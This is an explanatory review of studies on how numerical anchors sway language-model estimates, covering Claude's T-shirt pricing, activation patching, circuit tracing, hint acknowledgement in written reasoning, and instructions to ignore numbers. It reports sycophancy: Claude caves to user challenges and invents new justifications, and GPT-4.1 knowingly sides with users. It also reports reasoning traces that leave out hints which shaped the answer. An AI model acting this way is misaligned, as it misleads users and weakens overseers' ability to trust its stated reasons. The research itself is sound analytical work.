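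The order in which evidence arrives does not affect a Bayesian's final estimate. In both versions, Claude had the same product description, suggested price and source. Stating its own answer first gave Claude no new evidence about T-shirts, so it should have made no difference. But when Claude answered first, the user then questioned its answer, which suggests that Claude was giving way to social pressure. People in the experiment with moving dots also committed to an answer first, but they erred in the opposite direction.

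The effect of changing the suggestion's source also suggests that Claude was not weighing evidence when it was challenged. When Claude saw a suggestion of $52 first, its average recommendation fell by $2.66 if the suggestion came from an intern and by $7.92 if it came from the consulting firm McKinsey. If Claude had been weighing evidence, the source should still have made a difference after a challenge, but Claude then adopted $52 in 99% of conversations about the intern's suggestion and 100% of those about McKinsey's. At $100, the source still mattered, but not in a sensible order. Claude adopted McKinsey's price 79% of the time, another language model's price equally often, and a price from an unnamed "previous analysis" 90% of the time.

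Claude also changed its reasons to fit the new price. In one conversation, it had recommended $48 as a competitive launch price. After hearing that an intern suggested $160, it moved the same T-shirt into the luxury category and defended $160. Claude was much harder to move to $10, which only 13% of conversations reached after all the challenges. Perhaps this is because $10 is below the $12 unit cost given in the prompt, while justifying $160 only requires a more flattering description of the shirt.

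Not every model has this weakness. After one challenge, GPT-5.4 Mini adopted a suggested $47 in 26% of conversations, up from 5% when the suggestion came first, and it adopted $90 less than 1% of the time. It still distinguished between sources, adopting $47 from McKinsey 63% of the time and from an intern 4% of the time. The researchers dropped a third model, Gemini 3 Flash, after the first stage because its answers were unreliable and showed little systematic response to the price or its source.

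The wording changed along with the timing. The first version introduced the suggestion with "Please also note that", while the challenge questioned the model's answer and began the suggestion with "In fact". A user who objects may know something, so the objection itself could be weak evidence, though hardly enough to justify adopting an intern's price almost every time. The suggestion also came last in the conversation, and Cohen and Hage-Youssef cite Ben Natan and Tsur (2026), who found that models give way more often when the opposing view comes last.

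Three more follow-up messages would help to separate these explanations. The first would be "Are you sure?" with no price, to show how often the model changes its answer under pressure alone. The second would include the intern's suggestion without any challenge to the first answer. If Claude still adopted the price, recency or the order of the messages would be a better explanation than pressure. The third would include a challenge to the answer, followed by a randomly generated price. Comparing the result with the response to a neutral mention of the same price would show how much of the shift came from the challenge.

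## Evidence from token probabilities and internal activations

With an open model, researchers can calculate the probability of every candidate answer and see how a number in the prompt changes the whole distribution. They can also trace the change to parts of the prompt or the network. This could help separate anchoring from evidence use, because a model might reach the same estimate through different internal processes.

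### Probabilities of 101 answers

In *Anchors in the Machine*, Felipe Valencia-Clavijo tested six open models, all small and now very old: Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B, Falcon-RW-1B, Phi-2, GPT-Neo-125M and GPT-2. The prompts mentioned a number, usually from a wheel or spinner, then asked whether some group's share of the countries in the United Nations was higher or lower. Valencia-Clavijo calculated each model's probability for every whole-number answer from 0% to 100%, rescaled the 101 probabilities to sum to 1, and used them to calculate the average answer.

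For South American countries, Gemma-2B's average was 23.4% with an anchor of 10 and 52.1% with an anchor of 65, which gives an anchoring index of 0.52. The typical shift across the six models with these anchors was 7.2 points, an index of 0.13. On the original question about African countries, Llama-2-7B's average was 0.1% after an anchor of 10 and 63% after an anchor of 65. A model repeating the published result would have given 25% and 45%, so memory of the experiment is unlikely to explain that gap.

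The significance tests are less useful than the sizes of the shifts. They check whether the average log-probability of the 101 answers changed, which can happen without the estimate moving much. A 1.5-point shift in Phi-2's estimate was highly significant, while a 53-point shift in Llama-2-7B's was not significant. The 101 probabilities also come from the same model and prompt, so they are not independent observations, as the paper acknowledges.

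### How much the anchor contributes

Valencia-Clavijo then measured the number's contribution with the Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power. It is the average difference that one part makes when added to every possible combination of the other parts. The prompt had four fields: the scene, the comparison question, the request for an estimate, and the anchor. For a given answer, the anchor's Banzhaf value is

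$$\beta_{\text{anchor}} = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S} \left[ v(S \cup \{\text{anchor}\}) - v(S) \right]$$

where $n$ is the number of fields, $S$ is any set of fields without the anchor, and $v(S)$ is the log-probability of the answer when the prompt contains only the fields in $S$.

Suppose the library prompt has just two fields, the anchor and the question, and the answer is 95,000:

| Fields in the prompt | Probability of 95,000 | Log-probability |
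|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.001 | −6.91 |
| Anchor only | 0.004 | −5.52 |
| Question only | 0.30 | −1.20 |
| Both | 0.35 | −1.05 |

Adding the anchor raises the log-probability by 1.39 without the question and by 0.15 with it, so its Banzhaf value, the average of the two, is 0.77. Most of that value comes from the prompt without the question. The four-field version has the same weakness, because seven of its eight comparisons use incomplete prompts, including one where only the anchor remains and the prompt is little more than "65. 65?"

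The estimate sometimes shifted without a larger contribution from the anchor field. GPT-Neo-125M's average answer was 4 to 11 points higher after the high anchor than after the low one in all ten comparisons, but in eight of them the anchor field contributed less with the high anchor.

This can happen because the study averages the contribution over all 101 answers. Suppose there were only two possible answers, 20% and 80%, and the low anchor added 1 to the log-probability of 20%, the high anchor added 0.6 to that of 80%, and neither affected the other answer. The estimate would move towards the anchor both times, but the average contribution would fall from 0.5 with the low anchor to 0.3 with the high one. If both anchors added the same amount, the average contributions would be equal and the measure would miss the anchoring. Comparing the anchor's contribution to nearby answers with its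 contribution to distant ones would be more informative.

Valencia-Clavijo also combines the shifts and contributions into a single sensitivity score. GPT-Neo-125M gets a negative score even though its estimates always moved towards the anchor, so the score is a poor way to rank models by how strongly they anchor.

### Activation patching

To see what happens between the prompt and the answer, researchers need to look at activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token. Within each layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and a feed-forward block processes each token separately.

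Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these techniques for non-experts, describes the basic experiment as two prompts and three runs. For the library question, the steps would be:

1. Run the model on the prompt with 200,000 and save its activations.
2. Run it on the same prompt with 100,000 and record the probabilities of its answers.
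3. Run the second prompt again, but replace the activation at one layer and one token with the saved one.

If the third run's answers move towards those of the first, the replaced activation carried enough information about the number to change the answer. Repeating the third run for every layer and token shows where that information affects the answer.

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* uses a variant on Llama-3.1-8B. Instead of a second prompt, the researchers added random noise to the initial activations of key words, including the anchor and the subject of the question. They then restored the original activations one at a time and measured how far the answer probabilities returned to normal:

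$$\text{recovery} = D(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{noisy}}) - D(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{restored}})$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The researchers used ten questions on which the model had shown anchoring, of which six were two-step and four were one-step.

On the two-step questions, restoring the anchor or the words "higher" and "lower" helped only before the middle layers. These words mattered no more than the subject of the question did. Llama's own reply of "higher" or "lower" hardly mattered, which is weak evidence that it was not simply making its estimate consistent with that reply. Irrelevant numbers in the one-step questions also had little effect in the higher layers, and the researchers conclude that anchoring is shallow.

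That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. A model predicts its next token from the final activation at the last position in the prompt. Once attention has copied the number's information to later tokens, restoring the activation at the number's own position makes little difference, and in the last layer it makes none. By this measure, almost any word becomes less important in deeper layers, even if the model still uses its information at other positions. To find out when the number starts to affect the answer, researchers would need to patch the last position, and the study does not report results for that position separately.

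The choice of which token position to patch can change which layers look important. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) patched the last token in a model that reads text and images, to transfer the model's impression of one newspaper's credibility to another. This had no effect until layer 19 of 28. The experiment on numbers patched a different position, so the two results don't show that models judge sources later than they read numbers.

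The recovery measure also does not capture the direction of the anchor's effect. Adding noise to the anchor disrupts the prompt, and restoring the anchor undoes the disruption, whether or not the anchor had moved the estimate closer to its own value.

### Tracing a slot-machine number

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) avoided several of these problems in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*. They turned 100 questions from human anchoring experiments into multiple-choice questions with nine numerical options. They preceded each question with a sentence about a slot machine stopping on a low or high number. In the control prompt, they replaced the number with a string of Xs of the same token length. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

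All four models moved towards the anchors on average. The low and high shifts add up to an anchoring index of roughly 0.34 for the instruction-tuned Qwen and 0.25 for the base version, but less than 0.1 for either Llama. To trace the effect, the researchers used the gap between two of the model's raw scores:

$$m = \text{score of the correct option} - \text{score of the anchor's option}$$

A slot-machine number lowers $m$ when it makes its own option more competitive, and $m$ fell on average in every model. For high anchors, changes in $m$ followed the shift in the average answer fairly well in the base models, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.75. The correlation was only 0.18 in the instruction-tuned Llama, so that model's circuit may have less to do with its change in estimates.

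Patching every component separately would take a huge number of runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each activation by the gradient, which is how much $m$ would respond to a small change in that activation:

$$\text{estimated effect} \approx (a_{\text{anchor}} - a_{\text{control}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

The researchers applied this to nodes (individual attention heads and feed-forward blocks) and to edges (the connections between them). The most accurate version averaged the gradient over several points between the control and anchored prompts. They then built circuits from the highest-ranked nodes or edges. To test each circuit with real patching, they ran the control prompt, kept the circuit's activations, and replaced all other activations with those from the anchored prompt. If $m$ is 5 for the control prompt, 3 for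 the anchored one and 4.8 in this mixed run, the circuit has recovered 90% of the difference.

Averaged over circuits of different sizes, the best edge method scored between 0.92 and 0.97, while the node methods scored between 0.36 and 0.71. Random edges still scored 0.25 to 0.33 because the average includes the complete network, which recovers everything. The anchor's effect seems to depend more on particular connections than on a few "biased" components.

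In Llama, the important edges started mostly in the earlier layers, which broadly matches the patching result for that family. In Qwen, they started in the middle and later layers, so anchoring isn't shallow in every model, even if it is in Llama.

### Whether the circuits transfer

Owusu and colleagues also tested whether a circuit found with one anchor or model version worked for another. The table gives the share of the difference in $m$ that the top 5% of edges recovered. Random sets of edges of the same size recovered almost nothing. A value above 1 means that the circuit produced more than the full difference.

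| Model tested | Anchor | Its own circuit | Circuit for the opposite anchor | Circuit from the other version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, base | Low | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Qwen, base | High | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| Qwen, tuned | Low | 0.89 | 1.74 | 1.86 |
| Qwen, tuned | High | 1.07 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Llama, base | Low | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Llama, base | High | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Llama, tuned | Low | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
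| Llama, tuned | High | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

In the base models, circuits for low and high anchors were practically interchangeable. They transferred less reliably in the tuned models, where the opposite anchor's circuit recovered between 46% and 174% of the difference. Circuits also transferred unevenly between base and tuned versions, especially for low anchors. Yet the base and tuned circuits shared about 65% of their edges, nearly as many as the low and high circuits did, so counting shared edges is a poor substitute for testing whether a circuit works.

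The slot-machine number is irrelevant to the answer, so the effect these circuits carry shouldn't be there. But the multiple-choice format may have shaped these circuits. The anchor was always one of the nine options, so a model could find the slot-machine number in the list and favour its letter. A model writing its own estimate has no such list, and the researchers warn that their results may not extend to open-ended answers.

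### Copying

A compact pathway from the number to the answer suggests copying, which language models are known to do. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that models gave a higher probability to any word that had already appeared in the prompt. For example, when the random word "Promotion" came before a question about what colour mangoes are inside, a model became more likely to answer "Promotion". The probabilities of such words were initially tiny but could rise by a factor of 10 to 100, which corresponds to a $\delta$ of about 2.3 to 4.6 for the fixed nudge described earlier. Switching off 3% to 10% of the attention heads removed most of the effect.

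Copying depends somewhat on meaning, since false statements had a stronger effect than true ones. It may also be separable from useful reading of the prompt. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) switched off 80 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. This greatly reduced harmful copying, but the model could still complete ordinary facts and do simple tasks that required using the prompt.

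Copying a token is not quite the same as anchoring, though. A model that copies 65 should become more likely to answer 65, but not 60 or 70. One could check for copying in Valencia-Clavijo's probabilities by removing the anchor's own value from the 101 answers, rescaling the rest and recalculating the average. If the shift disappears, copying explains it. If most of it remains, the anchor also made nearby numbers more likely, which could result from either mechanical anchoring or evidence use.

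The location and size of a pathway can't show whether a model is anchoring or using a number as evidence, because both require it to read the number and carry it to the answer. Evidence use could well start in the early layers and involve few connections. It should also use the same circuit for low and high anchors, since a good forecaster would handle high and low reports the same way.

### The missing comparison

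A better test is whether the model processes informative and irrelevant anchors through the same pathway. No published study appears to have made this comparison with numerical anchors, but two come close.

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, compared the effects of putting irrelevant or helpful sentences before factual questions. Before asking for the capital of Germany, for example, they might add "Computers are useful" or "Germany's capital city is Berlin." In five models, they ranked the attention heads most associated with interference from irrelevant text and those most involved in retrieving helpful answers. The two top-20 lists shared only three to six heads.

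Blocking the heads' access to the added sentence gave mixed support for separate pathways. In Llama, when the sentence was helpful, blocking the heads found only on the interference list reduced the correct answer's score by 0.06, while blocking those found only on the retrieval list reduced it by 0.49. Mistral and GPT-2 XL showed the same pattern. But in Pythia, blocking the interference heads impaired the use of helpful text more, and in Qwen it worsened the effect of irrelevant text.

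These results don't apply directly to anchoring, because "Computers are useful" doesn't suggest any capital city, whereas a slot machine's 200,000 is a possible answer to the library question. The sentences also differed in both content and relevance, so the heads may have been responding to the presence of the answer.

*Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) compared prompts in which either a verified expert or the user endorsed the same answer to a question. It identified a signal for the speaker in the activations of three models. Changing this signal from expert to user removed 55% to 61% of the difference in how far the models followed the two speakers. A model's internal representation of the source can therefore affect how much it relies on a claim. However, the claims were answer options, not numerical estimates, and the effect could be deference to an expert's standing.

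The missing experiment could combine the slot-machine study's methods with the random-generator and reference-source prompts from *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. Researchers would find a circuit for each source and test whether it worked for the other. They would also patch only the activations for the source's description, leaving the number alone:

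| How the model treats the number | Do the circuits transfer? | Does patching the source change the shift? |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical anchoring only | Yes | No |
| One pathway, with a strength that depends on the source | Yes | Yes |
| Separate pathways for noise and evidence | Poorly | Yes |

The second test is essential because a shared circuit alone would be consistent with either of the first two rows. Even with that test, researchers would need to vary the source's stated error to rule out that the model is just responding to the word "reliable".

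The experiment also needs an open model that moves part of the way towards a random number and clearly further towards the same number from a good source. Random numbers hardly moved gpt-oss-120b's single estimates, so there would be almost no effect to trace. Qwen3-8B nearly copied them, so a better source could hardly increase the shift.

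## Evidence from written reasoning and instructions to ignore the number

Tracing a number through a network takes an open model and a lot of work. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it requires only access to the text. If the reasoning for the library estimate includes "the user may know this town, so I'll go a little higher", that settles the question in favour of evidence use only if models reliably write down what influenced their estimates.

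### How often models mention a hint

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint pointing to a particular option. The hints included a visual pattern, metadata and an invitation to agree with someone. They changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those with a hint. Young then used pattern matching and a panel of three language models to check whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence.

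The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. For sycophancy hints, which most resemble a number supplied by a user, the rate was 53.9%. Chen and colleagues found lower rates in 2025 with the same six kinds of hint, which Young gives as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

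These rates depend on which text researchers check and how they classify it. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so reading only the answers misses most of them. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and on sycophancy hints some of the classifiers agreed with each other barely more often than chance.

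Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If models treat anchors the same way, their written reasoning will mention the numbers they reject but not the ones they use. These experiments used answer options instead of numerical anchors, and nobody seems to have tested whether the pattern holds for anchors.

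### Misreading the reasoning

If a model's written reasoning doesn't mention a number, that is often weak evidence that the number had no effect. Suppose a number changes half of a model's estimates, and the model mentions it in 10% of the cases where it had no effect. If the model also mentions it in 40% of the cases where it did have an effect, about the lowest rate in Young's experiment, then silence lowers the probability that the number had an effect from 50% to 40%. If the model mentions it in 90% of those cases, about the highest rate, silence lowers the probability to 10%.

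A sound argument can also mislead if the number influenced one of its assumptions. Suppose the model with the 200,000 in its prompt writes that the town has 10,000 residents and that such libraries hold about 9.5 books per resident, which makes 95,000. Without the anchor, it writes 6 books per resident, which makes 60,000. Both per-resident figures are plausible and the multiplication is correct. If the anchor influenced the choice of 9.5, the written reasoning doesn't show it, even though the rest is accurate.

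*Thought Branches* (2025) proposes finding such steps by making the model rewrite its reasoning many times from different points. This lets researchers tell whether a hint causes plainly illogical reasoning or adds a slight bias that builds up silently. For the library, they could cut the anchored reasoning after each sentence, remove the anchor from the prompt and let the model finish. If the answers average 60,000 when the cut comes just before the 9.5 and 95,000 when it comes just after, the anchor affected the answer through that figure.

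Mentioning a hint doesn't prove that it had an effect either. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model may mention a hint only when checking its finished answer. The paper's test adds a statement to the prompt that a Stanford professor favours a randomly chosen option, and examines only the cases where the model switches to that option. It uses a language model instead of a keyword search to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The paper also argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. The library calculation shows how this can happen, because the model really did multiply 10,000 by 9.5.

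Even if a model always reported a number's influence, its reports would not show whether it was anchoring or using the number as evidence. "The user mentioned 200,000, so I went higher" could be a true report from a model that weighs what the user knows, or from one that would have gone just as high if the number had come from a slot machine. Researchers still have to change the number's source to tell these cases apart.

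### Longer reasoning

If written reasoning corrected for anchors, more of it should reduce anchoring. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Obada Kraishan tested this on seven models from four families, using 30 of the management scenarios by Malberg and colleagues, five of which were about anchoring. Kraishan compared each reasoning model with a non-reasoning model from the same family, or with itself with reasoning turned off, and set limits on reasoning that ranged from 0 to 8,192 tokens.

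The limits had little effect on how much the models actually wrote:

| Model | Limit 0 | Limit 1,024 | Limit 4,096 | Limit 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Can't switch off | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 (reasoning) | Can't switch off | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

Raising the token limit eightfold lengthened Claude's reasoning by about 40% and the other models' by less than 10%. Kraishan therefore compared each model's bias with the number of tokens it actually used.

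All seven models shifted towards the anchors. The average shift was 0.163 of the answer scale, or about 1.6 steps on a scale with 11 options, and it didn't reliably shrink as the reasoning got longer. Across all six biases in the study, the reasoning models were slightly more biased than their partners, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .157). Five anchoring scenarios are too few to rule out a modest benefit from reasoning, and the longest reasoning averaged only about 3,400 tokens.

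The result also doesn't show that the models reasoned badly. Kraishan treats the anchors as irrelevant, but a model could reasonably take the percentages in these scenarios as hints about what is normal. Another thousand tokens of reasoning would then give it no grounds to change its estimate.

The instruction to restate every number did slightly better, but it reduced the anchoring effect by only 0.015 on average, less than a tenth of its size, and the reduction just missed significance (p = .057). A test that counted only the direction of each result could not have reached significance with five scenarios, because five results in the same direction happen by chance one time in 16. The control prompts also lacked the extra line, so the line itself may have changed the answers.

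### Why other studies favour reasoning models

The reasoning models in the SynAnchors experiment had the lowest shares of anchored questions, and QwQ lost less than Qwen2.5 in the price negotiations. The type of question may explain part of the difference. A model can estimate a pelican's weight by recalling facts and doing arithmetic, but no calculation produces the correct share of a marketing budget.

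Kraishan also compared models within families, whereas the SynAnchors reasoning models were among the largest in that study and probably knew more of the answers. Reasoning might make a model's answers more consistent, which would lower the SynAnchors error measure even if the anchors influenced the answers just as much. In the negotiations, o1 beat GPT-4o only after a warning, so reasoning may help mainly when a model has some information about where the number came from.

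Less movement isn't always an improvement, though. Jhang ran Gemini 3.8 Flash at low and high reasoning effort in the experiment with random and reliable sources. At high effort, the anchoring index for random numbers was 0.03, compared with 0.04 at low effort, while the index for the reference source fell from 0.22 to 0.01. These results are descriptive and have wide intervals, and Flash could already answer many of the questions correctly. But someone who tested only the reference source would have concluded that reasoning reduced anchoring, when the model might only have been using less of the evidence.

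### Copied numbers and correct answers

Jhang also gave models belief-updating problems, in which Bayes' rule gives the exact answer. In one, 1% of people have some property, and a test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. The task is to find the probability that someone who tests positive has the property. Of 10,000 people, 100 have the property and 90 of them test positive, as do 990 of the other 9,900. The answer is 90 / (90 + 990), or 8.33%.

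When the problem laid out the figures clearly and asked for a single number, all six model configurations were within about 0.02 percentage points of the correct answer on average. Smaller models made much larger errors when the same kind of problem was written as a story. To check whether they were copying, Jhang measured the echo rate, the share of answers within 0.75 points of one of the three percentages in the story.

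A direct count of copies is useful because an average index can mislead. Qwen3-8B's index of 0.946 for random numbers would indicate near-perfect copying, but its 95% interval runs from −0.20 to 2.24. With the reference source, the same model's index was −0.37, which suggests erratic answers more than steady copying. The index of 0.039 for gpt-oss-120b is also very uncertain, with an interval from −0.92 to 0.97.

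Echoes and errors are different things, as four possible answers to the problem above show:

| Answer | Repeats a number from the problem | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Yes | 81.7 |
| 45% | No | 36.7 |
| 20% | No | 11.7 |
| 10% | Yes | 1.7 |

A model that went from answering 10% to answering 45% would copy less and be much further from the truth.

Something like this happened when Jhang changed the answer scale. Four models without built-in reasoning solved 16 story problems on a scale of 0 to 100, 0 to 13 or 0 to 15. When the stories gave percentages, 31.3% of responses on the 0 to 100 scale contained a number copied exactly from the story, compared with 0.8% and 1.6% on the smaller scales. Yet the average error was about 6.8 points larger on both smaller scales.

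The models may have kept copying in a converted form. On the scale of 0 to 13, 90% becomes 11.7, so a model that answers 11.7 has copied the value without copying the digits. A looser measure, which converted answers back to percentages before comparing them, showed no reliable change. Less copying also doesn't always come with larger errors. In an earlier exploratory run, Qwen3-8B copied less on the scale of 0 to 13, and its average error was smaller, 21 points compared with 33.

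The response format mattered as well. In another experiment with the same four models, the average errors on belief-updating problems were:

| Response format | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One number | 5.05 |
| Arithmetic written out, then one number | 0.76 |
| Five estimates | 7.75 |
| Five estimates with weights | 10.51 |

The weights made the results worse by changing the estimates the models gave. Weighting the same five estimates instead of taking a plain average changed the error by only about 0.05 points.

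Writing out the arithmetic removed 85% of the error, so written reasoning can help a great deal when a calculation leads to the answer, but its effect depends on what the model writes. In an exploratory format, models gave a starting value, then a shift, then a final estimate, much like the process described in the adjustment account of anchoring. Compared with giving one number, this format raised GPT-4o-mini's average error from 15.7 to 25.4 points but lowered a larger Nemotron model's from 24.1 to 16.7.

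All three percentages in these problems are relevant, so a model that repeats the 90% as its answer may be misusing good evidence rather than anchoring mechanically.

### Ignoring a number and never seeing it

Someone who suspects that a number is distorting a model's estimate can tell the model to ignore the number, or ask again in a new conversation without it. The instruction requires the model to estimate what it would have answered if the number had not appeared, while the new conversation produces that answer directly.

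Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, compared these approaches using race and gender instead of numbers. Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 made 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. The researchers varied the person's race and gender, and also wrote a blind version of each scenario that mentioned neither. They then measured how far the log-odds of "yes" were from the blind answer:

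| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted copy in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. The extra text may explain part of this shift, since several instructions also made the models more likely to say yes overall. But the instructions did partly reduce the average differences between groups, and with the redacted copy the researchers could no longer detect any. A model can therefore treat groups equally on average while giving answers quite different from its blind answers.

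The same could happen with anchors. A model whose baseline is 60,000 might answer 75,000 after both a high and a low anchor when told to ignore them. Its anchoring index would be zero, but it wouldn't have returned to its baseline.

Christian and Mazor then let the models send a question to a fresh copy of themselves, which could see only what the first model included. When the researchers supplied the answer of a properly blinded copy, both models usually adopted it, and their answers were closer to the blind ones than with no instruction. The models didn't reliably consult a copy on their own. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen did so 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 24%.

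Christian and Mazor also used 60 disputes to test deference to the user, which can look like evidence use when the user supplies an anchor. GPT-4.1 favoured whichever side the user claimed, but when told not to be sycophantic, it favoured the other side. When shown the verdict of a copy that hadn't been told which side was the user's, it adopted that verdict 83% of the time if the verdict favoured the user and 76% of the time if it didn't. They conclude that the model was sometimes knowingly siding with the user.

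### When the instruction works

Instructions to ignore information sometimes work. In another of Jhang's experiments, models judged how likely an outcome was, then learned that it had happened and had to reconstruct their original prediction. Without an instruction to ignore the outcome, GPT-6.1 Sol's reconstructed ratings were about 46 points higher than its original ones. With the instruction, they were about 2 points lower, a slight overcorrection.

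This doesn't show that the 46-point rise was a bias. An event that has happened has a probability of 100%, so the model may have given a sensible answer to a question it had misunderstood. The instruction may only have clarified the question.

A model's response to an instruction to ignore an anchor is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose two models raise their library estimates by the same amount, one through mechanical anchoring and the other through evidence use. If both go back to 60,000 when told to ignore the number, the instruction has removed anchoring from one and evidence use from the other, but the results are identical. The response is easier to interpret when the instruction fails, as with Lou and Sun's expert hints.

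To find out what an instruction removes, researchers need to test it with both a random generator and a good source. Take the earlier model that combined the two kinds of influence, with an index of 0.3 for random numbers and 0.8 for the librarian's:

| What the instruction removes | Index, random generator | Index, librarian |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Mechanical anchoring only | 0 | 0.5 |
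| Evidence use only | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

If the number comes only from a random generator, an instruction that removes just mechanical anchoring looks the same as one that also removes evidence use. The instruction that removes both looks the most successful when the number comes only from a librarian, even though it makes the model discard a figure that should have moved its estimate halfway.
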